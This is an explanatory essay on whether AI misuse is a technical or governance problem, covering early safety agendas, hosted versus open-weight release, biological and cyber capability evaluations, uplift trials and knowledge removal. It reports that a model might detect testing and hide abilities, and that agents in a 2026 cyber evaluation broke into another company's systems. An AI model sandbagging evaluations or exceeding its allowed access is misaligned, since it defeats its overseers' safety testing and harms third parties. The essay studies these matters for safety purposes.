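# Is the misuse of AI a technical research problem or purely a governance problem?

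## The early view that misuse was a matter for policy

The misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of its developer. Examples include using a language model to write personalised scam emails and asking a chatbot to help build a weapon. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with harm from AI systems, usually distinguish misuse from accidents, in which a system causes harm that neither its designers nor its users intended. In the second half of the 2010s, several of the people who shaped the field's agenda, and some of its funders, assigned accidents to computer scientists and misuse mostly to experts in policy and strategy.

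Whether that division made sense depends on what engineering can do against a person with bad intentions. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to make misuse of an AI system harder, rarer or easier to trace, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests or checking a customer's identity. *Governance* is the laws, contracts, institutions and company rules that determine who may build, release or use a system, and how. The two are often used together, as when a company bans spam (governance) and runs software to find spammers on its servers (a safeguard).

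Misuse is a technical research problem to the extent that better software can make it succeed less often, or take more money or effort, while every law and company rule stays the same. If research could do neither, misuse would be purely a governance problem. Research doesn't have to eliminate misuse for part of the problem to be technical, just as locks reduce burglary even in cities that still need police.

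### What people wrote between 2016 and 2020

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an often-cited agenda for technical safety research from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sets out five research problems, all about accidents. It describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because that route is quicker, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it because it is rewarded when it sees no mess. It may throw out somebody's phone because it can't practically ask a human about every object. It may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while it is still learning, or use behavior it learned in an office on a factory floor, where it doesn't suit. In every case the designer and the user both want a clean workplace.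 The fault lies in the objective, the supervision or the training, and an engineer can change any of these and test again.

Misuse appears near the end of the paper under the label "Abuse", one of six related topics alongside privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy. It gets a single line, which asks how to prevent people from using machine-learning systems to attack or harm others. The citations suggest how little earlier work there was to build on. Amodei and colleagues cited six works on security, meaning what an adversary can do *to* a machine-learning system, but only one on abuse, an open letter about autonomous weapons with more than 20,000 signatures. But they wrote that research on all six topics had "both urgency and great promise".

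A footnote in the same paper uses two examples to distinguish security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face-recognition system is a security problem, because he attacks somebody else's AI. Training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website is abuse, because the criminal uses AI to attack people. In the abuse example the criminal builds the system himself, so no well-intentioned developer is in a position to add a safeguard. The case for technical work on misuse mostly concerns models that a company trains and strangers use.

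In May 2016 Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder, would make AI risk a priority. By misuse he meant authoritarians, terrorists or other seekers of power controlling enormously powerful technologies that AI had helped to create. He divided the useful work available along the same lines, matching accidents with "important technical problems" and misuse with the analysis of strategy and policy. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in different scenarios, with machine-learning researchers helping them to recognise which scenario was arriving. He was also wary of paying for this work, because people funded to think about misuse would have reasons to draw attention to it, which might bring on premature regulation.

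Karnofsky expected technical work on accidents to reduce misuse indirectly. Researchers disagreed widely about how serious accidents would be, and if the work showed that they were manageable, people could turn their attention to misuse. He did not suggest that techniques for making a system follow its designer's intentions might also make it refuse to help criminals.

The next month Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the Amodei paper as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund, and mentioned that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. The funder's web page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the division explicit, listing its interests as technical research to reduce accidents and strategic and policy work to prepare society. These texts agree, but they are not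 independent opinions because they come from a small circle of people who advised one another.

A year later, Dewey (2017), the funder's program officer for AI, drew the line more sharply. His talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* distinguished misalignment risks (whether AI systems reliably do what their operators want) from strategic risks (what influential actors do with powerful AI and in response to it). Dewey counted misuse as a strategic risk and said that developing a plan to limit it was work for full-time strategy experts. His reasons were partly practical. University machine-learning departments already had people with the skills for misalignment research, so a grant could start that work at once. But he knew of no natural academic home for strategy research, and he admitted that his organisation wasn't really sure how to build the field.

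Dewey's example of misuse was a government or company that gains a strong lead in AI and uses it against most people's interests. The misuser in this case is the system's operator, so making the system reliably do what its operator wants does not help and might make things worse. It was therefore reasonable to look for remedies outside technical research. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to a swindler using someone else's AI service. Dewey also praised joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind as alignment research. In that work, people rated an AI system's behaviour and the ratings guided its learning. Developers later used descendants of the method to train chatbots to decline harmful requests, so the research helped to address misuse as well as alignment.

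Dent (2018) came closest to outright pessimism. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, a short checklist for people who design predictive systems that went online in 2020, Dent wrote that there "isn't a lot you can do" about a person determined to misuse a system. Dent then turned to users in good faith, with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 as the example. The driver had used the car's assisted mode in conditions for which the company had not designed it. One American agency found no safety defect, but another found that the automatic controls had played a major role because the driver was able to switch them on in the wrong setting. The second finding weakens the case for pessimism, since an assisted mode that will not start on the wrong road protects careless drivers and at least puts an obstacle in the way of determined ones.

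By 2019 the division between misuse and accidents had attracted critics. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called it "a prevailing approach". People worried about misuse discussed reviewing research before publication and looked to biotechnology, another dual-use field, where the same knowledge can serve legitimate or harmful ends. People worried about accidents looked to machine-learning scientists, who might make systems easier to interpret and less brittle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both sides considered only the last step in a causal chain. For example, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its rivals.

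Raji and Dobbe (2020), in the workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, discussed the same crash and quoted the official finding of an "inadequate safety culture". They objected to discussing AI safety as though the designer always meant well. Neither pair of critics argued that misuse has a technical solution. But if accidents, which were treated as a problem for engineers, turn out to have causes in management and competition, it isn't safe to assume that misuse involves no engineering just because it was assigned to policy.

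None of these writers claimed that research could do nothing about misuse. Amodei and colleagues said roughly the opposite, Karnofsky and Dewey were deciding where to put staff and grants, and Dent wrote one sentence about people determined to misuse AI. Hardly anyone wrote that misuse is *purely* a governance problem, so readers have to infer that claim from how people divided the work.

### The argument in four premises

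The reconstruction goes like this:

1. A capable system serves whoever uses it.
2. What makes a use harmful is the user's intent, which the system cannot see.
3. A person whom one system refuses can turn to another.
4. So only control of people reduces misuse.

Ordinary experience with tools gives good support to the idea that a capability helps anyone who uses it, whatever their purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) compares AI in this respect to human intelligence, which can also be used to help or to harm. A program that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to defenders who want to repair them and to attackers who want to exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels differs very little from one that delivers explosives. Evidence against the idea would be a system that stays good at ordinary work but gives markedly worse help with serious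 harm, whoever asks. An example would be a model that can teach undergraduate biology but lacks the knowledge needed to help make a virus more dangerous.

The argument about intent is strongest when the system has only a single message. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the lethal dose of a common drug in the same words, and no software or human reader could tell them apart. However, very few people have an innocent reason to make certain requests. A system may also have other information, such as an account's history over several weeks or a verified employer. The premise would fail if software could use such information to identify most harmful requests while blocking few legitimate ones. Both rates matter, because software could stop every harmful request simply by blocking all requests.

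Whether a refused person can simply go elsewhere depends on what other systems are available, which can change from one year to the next. If an equally capable system without safeguards is free to download, a refusal delays the misuser by a few minutes. If the alternative is much weaker or takes skill to run, the refusal is a greater obstacle. Evidence that unguarded systems are less capable than guarded ones, by enough to matter for the harm in question, would count against the premise that misusers can simply go elsewhere. So would direct observation that people give up, lose time or get worse help after a refusal.

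The conclusion about controlling people does not quite follow, even if its premises are true. Even if software can do nothing, laws and punishments might also do little. The authorities must find a misuser before they can punish anyone, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks harder to trace. Laws also stop at borders, so a misuser can sometimes escape a strict country much as they can escape a strict chatbot. And a government or company that tries to control people soon needs tools, such as ways to link one person's accounts or detect machine-made videos. Any safeguard that reduces harm while the laws stay the same would count against the conclusion, as would any control on people that works only because of the research behind its tools.

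The argument also works only if its premises hold without exception. If a system serves misusers somewhat less well than other people, or detects bad intent some of the time, then research has a role, and the dispute is about how large that role is.

### Published code and hosted models

For the AI of the mid-2010s, the premises were close to true. Most systems did one narrow thing. A face-recognition program takes no requests in words, so it cannot decline one, and whether it finds a lost child or a dissident depends on who runs the cameras. Researchers also shared their work freely. Brundage and colleagues noted that many papers came with source code, and that other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Anyone dissatisfied with one program could download another or change the code.

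Today's version of this practice is the *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are public, so that anyone can run it, alter it, and retrain away any restraint the developer put in. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained why holding back part of a release is a poor remedy. Technical information is know-how, and no amount of it enables only the good uses, because a user who has enough to make the system work can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get nothing out of it unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. A developer also cannot take information back after a mistake or stop its first recipients from passing it on.

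A *hosted model* runs on the developer's own servers, so every request passes through the developer. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, this way, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared uses such as mass-produced disinformation. Customers needed approval, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), those it banned (spam), and those it judged case by case (social media posts). It could watch how people used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Google similarly limited a face-recognition service, which worked only on a particular set of celebrities and only for customers Google approved.

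Hosting weakens three of the four steps. The developer can offer some abilities and withhold others, so the system no longer has to serve everyone equally. A single message still doesn't reveal intent, but the developer can review a customer's whole record and ask who the customer is. Controlling people becomes partly an engineering task, because somebody has to build the monitoring and blocking software. Hosting doesn't affect the remaining step, about going elsewhere. A hosted model's safeguards help only to the extent that the model is more capable than the best one a misuser can download.

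Hosting can also fail as a barrier if a model's weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI already planned to publish them, so the leak only made them available earlier than intended. A company that wants to keep its weights private permanently has more to lose from a leak, and its other safeguards depend on computer security.

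### The early dissent

Brundage and colleagues made the first broad challenge to the division of labour. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, among them Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 agenda on accidents. They noted that the safety literature dealt with unintended harm and said they would focus on intentional harm. They recommended first that policymakers work closely with technical researchers on misuse, and second that researchers let misuse influence what they chose to study.

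They also offered an explanation, raised as a worry at the workshop, for why this was not already happening. Policymakers lacked technical understanding and might therefore write poor rules. Researchers avoided the subject because they feared that being associated with malicious use would tarnish their field and lead to funding cuts or premature regulation. Each group's lack of involvement made the other's worse. On this account, the division was partly due to reputation and habit, and the small number of researchers working on misuse is little evidence of whether the work would have succeeded.

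They proposed research on "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI capability from a central provider without ever receiving the code. GPT-3 was offered this way two years later. They also suggested secure chips that could stop people from copying a trained model, and "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They thought that limiting the spread of code was unlikely to fully succeed on its own, because well-resourced attackers could steal it, but that a combination of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable attackers. These were expert judgements based mostly on invented scenarios and comparisons with computer security, and the report tested no safeguards. The closest it came to a real case was the attempt by Reddit and other sites in the winter of 2017–18 to suppress face-swapped pornographic videos. The attempt did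 not fully succeed, but they thought it had at least somewhat slowed the spread among less sophisticated users.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was closer to an experiment. In February it announced the language model, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the later releases. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four universities and institutes studied the model in partnership with OpenAI. One looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it, and another at how well software could detect its writing.

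OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 among people with little grasp of machine learning, but this had declined by the middle of May, and OpenAI found no significant attempt to act on it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and sophisticated criminals are difficult to observe, and one would not expect to find them on public forums. Without a comparison case, it is also hard to tell how much the staged release helped to prevent misuse. GPT-2 may have been of little use for such campaigns whenever it was released, since getting a steady supply of convincing messages from it still took a lot of human supervision.

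Events in the same nine months supported the claim that people can go elsewhere. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2, but decided not to release the result after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer serve as a release strategy because motivated people could reproduce the work. Norms among researchers seem to have had some influence, but they did not keep a model of this kind out of circulation for a year.

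Looking back, Shevlane did not count the episode as controlled access. Restricting model size was a crude way to limit misuse, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and anyone who had downloaded one could modify it freely. His alternative, "structured access", combines two kinds of control. *Use controls* limit what people do with the system, and *modification and reproduction controls* stop them from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Use controls can be part of the software or the procedures around it. A developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medicine from its training data, or could leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Only the first changes the model, but both serve the same purpose, and a developer can choose between them based on cost and effectiveness.

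Shevlane listed some methods from the literature for building the same controls into models that people run on their own machines. They include networks that stop working properly if anyone changes their weights and networks that need a secret key. He considered this approach "an uphill struggle" because the user owns the hardware, and he thought hosting the model was a better way to control its use.

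The obvious objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He added that free distribution lets each user use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that many AI tools would mostly strengthen people who already have authority and money. Employees, for example, cannot easily use a surveillance system on their boss. This second answer has some force against the view that publication spreads power evenly. The first depends on competent regulators who are willing to act, which model design cannot provide. The most developed early case for technical control of misuse therefore also called for governance.

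### Yardsticks and misusers

The early dissenters could not say how well safeguards against misuse work, because hardly any existed to measure. Three measures are useful for the safeguards that developers have built since then: their performance in tests, the effort and money an attacker needs to get around them, and evidence that they reduce harm. A safeguard can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

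Researchers test how often a safeguard stops harmful requests, and how often it mistakenly stops legitimate ones, under conditions they choose. These figures are the easiest to obtain, but they tend to overstate how well the safeguard works, because a test includes only the attacks that someone thought of and real attackers can think of others.

One way to judge a safeguard is by how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to get past it. A safeguard that always fails eventually may still be worth having if it takes an expert a week to beat. One that stops 99 of 100 attacks in a test may be nearly worthless if anyone can copy the hundredth from a website.

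Evidence of less harm would show that there were fewer victims than there would otherwise have been. Everybody ultimately wants this evidence, but it is very hard to get because misusers hide, the most feared harms are rare, and someone turned away by one company may do the same damage with another company's product. OpenAI's monitoring of the forums was an attempt to get this kind of evidence, and its weaknesses are typical.

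The answers also depend on who is attacking. Solaiman and colleagues ranked malicious actors by skill and resources, from curious or ideological amateurs, to programmers who could build a tool for spam, to well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. That scale leaves out the system's owners, whom Dewey had in mind. Adding them gives four kinds of misuser to distinguish.

A novice has a harmful aim but little relevant skill, and depends on the model for knowledge or step-by-step guidance. Modest obstacles may be enough here, since a person who could easily work around them would probably not have needed the model so much. A skilled group, such as a criminal gang with programmers, mainly wants speed and scale. It can try many ways past a safeguard and share the one that works, but it has to make a profit, so added costs may push it to a different tool or a different crime. A state has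 the resources to overcome almost any obstacle that a safeguard creates. It can also steal a model's weights or train its own model, so a safeguard on somebody else's product can usually only slow it down or reveal what it is doing. Those who control the system, whether a company's leaders or a government that controls the company, can switch the safeguards off, so any restraint on them has to come from law and institutions.

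## Testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm

Before a developer pays for safeguards to keep novices or criminal gangs from using a model's dangerous abilities, it needs to know whether the model has any. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model could give meaningful help with a dangerous task. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the developer a better idea of which safeguards the model needs. The best-known evaluations concern biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and cyberattacks.

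### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is and what they want to do. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software. The main biology scenario in OpenAI's evaluation of the agent was a novice trying to cause severe harm. OpenAI divided the attacker's work into five stages, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen.

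The evaluators then look for tasks along that path where such a person would probably get stuck. Someone who has found a procedure online may still fail because an experiment goes wrong and they can't tell why. Many test questions therefore concern troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, things people in a field know but rarely write down. OpenAI wrote some of its questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, and did not publish them, so that models could not learn the answers in training.

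Next, the evaluators test the model without its safeguards. A refusal reveals little about what a model knows, so OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, and tried various prompts and tools to get its best performance. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound, because someone else might get more out of the model with further training or better tools. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

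The developer compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. No test score corresponds exactly to those words, so somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards. A company could do all the earlier steps well and still release the model recklessly, because only its own promises or the law oblige it to act on what it found.

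### Question sets

The cheapest design is an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions, and that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions, close to the 22% in the Hindustan Times article.

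Anyone with access to such a test can run it on every new model and compare the scores. But the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam* report treats a score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Novices also get less from a model than its own score would suggest. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices who took the test with the help of language models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. The novices may have had weaker models, which would explain part of the difference. People who can't judge an answer probably also ask worse questions and sometimes reject good advice.

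Whether a model is "better than experts" depends on the questions and the experts. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent and several earlier models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, none reached 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On the questions about tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but below 80%, the experts' consensus score.

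Question sets are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that can't answer troubleshooting questions, even after serious attempts to bring out its best performance, probably couldn't teach a would-be bioterrorist much. But a model that answers all of them may still be little help with the laboratory work itself. While models did badly, an exam was nearly enough to justify releasing them with light safeguards. Now that models outscore virologists on some of these exams, developers have lost their easiest way to show that a model is harmless.

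### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model as an attacker might and judge how much it helps. They can follow up on a promising answer and notice abilities that nobody thought to write a question about. OpenAI had seven experts in biological safety and security spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It answered questions about as well as a subject expert but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with software.

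The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back months and thousands of dollars. The experts were still concerned about a resourceful novice who persisted anyway.

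Eight people from SecureBio tested the same product. They gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But during some of their other tests, the product seemed to change. It replied after one short step of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches, and its scores fell below o3's. Outside testers can't do much about this because the developer controls the product.

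Red-teaming relies on the opinions of a few experts, usually with no comparison group. A virologist may also overestimate how much the model would help a novice, because she automatically fills in what it left out and spots errors that would ruin a beginner's experiment.

### The first controlled trials

The developer ultimately wants to know the *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already have. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare the results. Two organisations published early trials in January 2024. The models they used are now far out of date, but the difficulties they ran into have persisted.

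*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether language models helped people plan such attacks. RAND, a research institute, organised 12 teams of three people, who played malicious groups in four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 compared with 3.52 for the others. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would be common even if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to act on.

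With 12 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It also partly measured safeguards, because one of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. RAND added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and that team's plan received the highest score. But Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature, and concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model.

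OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, with the experts using a version that did not refuse requests. In sessions of up to five hours, participants answered questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

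That verdict depended on a statistical correction that made significance harder to reach. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to the correction, and that the result would have counted as significant without it. Walsh also thought that both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because they had tested only planning and finding information, and nobody in either trial had tried to make anything. A more general problem is that significance tests guard against reporting an effect that isn't there, whereas a safety evaluator has more to fear from missing a real one. OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance alone.

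### The trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind in which people did the physical work. It took place at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, working on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is a common tool in gene therapy, not a dangerous pathogen. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

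Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without classifiers, the separate programs that developers use to block harmful requests and answers. The main measure, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

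Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine participants succeeded, and one more success in the model group would have evened the count. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

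Other measures suggest that the models did help somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). It became significant among people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the dropouts means the two groups are no longer strictly random. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

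Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They did this analysis after the main result was in, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered beforehand. For the whole core sequence of tasks, the same analysis estimated an improvement of 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying the 1.42 figure across three tasks would instead give a nearly threefold improvement, but that calculation works only if the tasks are independent and the models help equally with each.

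The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn the average novice into a competent virologist. It does not settle whether they gave novices a modest uplift. The average novice may also be the wrong person to study, if the danger comes from a few unusually persistent ones. And because the control group had no AI, the trial measured what all the leading models together add to the internet. A company about to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to the models people can already get, including open-weight ones. Researchers could measure this, which would test the old argument that a misuser can go elsewhere, but none of these three trials did.

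How long the result will hold depends on why the novices failed. If they failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge, such as manual skill, a better chatbot wouldn't change much. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits that explanation. But the models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* in November 2026, a later analysis of the chat transcripts by SecureBio and RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the null result may not apply to models released since the trial.

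Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already reached a more alarming conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND. They argued from examples that existing models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Both conclusions could be right, because a model may be able to give correct guidance to a person who knows what to ask, while most beginners fail to get that guidance or fail to carry it out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio made the related point that even if every piece of information is already online, it matters whether someone can ask for a synthesis or must hunt for the pieces.

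### What evaluations have triggered

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing its weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but its policy at the time required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold.

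OpenAI did much the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could add up to crossing it even if none looked important alone. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as "High", again acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence.

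The first such announcement about computer attacks came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, so the evaluation affected development as well as release.

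Three weeks later the company had positive evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Since it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI declared that the model met the Critical threshold. It planned to release the model with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a group of testers.

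In four of these five announcements, the trigger was that the developer could not rule out a danger. The exception was in computer security, probably because evaluators there can let a model attack a copy of a real system and see whether the attack works. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could start an epidemic, so biologists have to infer the answer from exams, opinions and harmless substitutes, all of which leave room for doubt.

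It makes sense to add safeguards when a company cannot rule out a danger, since a needless safeguard annoys some scientists and a missing one might contribute to a pandemic. But whether a company can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as the model. Crude tests would leave it unable to rule out much, but if it made little effort to bring out the model's abilities, it could rule out nearly any danger. Companies can therefore benefit from careless testing under this rule unless somebody else checks their work.

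### Objections to the tests

One complaint is that models improve faster than the tests. OpenAI had to replace a cyber test as soon as Astra got a perfect score. Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after it ended, and their participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Evaluators can write harder tests, and results from an old model still provide a baseline for judging new ones. Companies can also add safeguards before the trials finish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But laboratory trials are still too slow to inform decisions about releasing the models they test.

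A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by hiding an ability that would lead to restrictions. This would matter most where a low score is taken as evidence that a model is safe. Training a helpful-only version removes refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will show its full ability. High scores are less vulnerable. When Astra exploited a previously unknown flaw, it clearly had the ability to do so, whether or not it had detected the test.

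Testing a model without its safeguards can do damage. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems, and it plans to recommend security measures to outside testers who run risky evaluations.

The strongest objection is that developers evaluate their own models. They choose the scenarios, run most of the tests and interpret thresholds they wrote themselves, and they lose money if they find a danger. Walsh pointed out in 2024 that paying outsiders to do the research doesn't fully solve this, because universities and non-profits may not get access to unreleased models or to "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse requests. Access has improved since then. SecureBio tested the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic's *Responsible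 Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, provides for regular Risk Reports and for external review of them. SecureBio has since reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of the first report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It called the review "the first of its kind", as quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* in July 2026.

Outside reviewers still depend on the developers for access, and often for money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies support, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the trial's design. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among those that most need independent testing.

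## Removing hazardous knowledge from a model

By 2026 several developers could no longer rule out that their models might help someone with a biological attack. One response is to remove the knowledge that such help requires. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, so a user who finds the right wording may get it out. No wording can make a model explain how to make a virus spread more easily if it never learned how.

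Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model before training or remove it afterward. *Data filtering* removes hazardous documents from the training data, so the model never learns from them. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Much of the early research was on unlearning, which costs far less to try because it doesn't require training a new model from scratch.

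### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Researchers who want to remove knowledge need a way to measure how much is left. In early 2024 the developers' own tests were mostly private, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a public set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions. The set in use in 2026 is smaller, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

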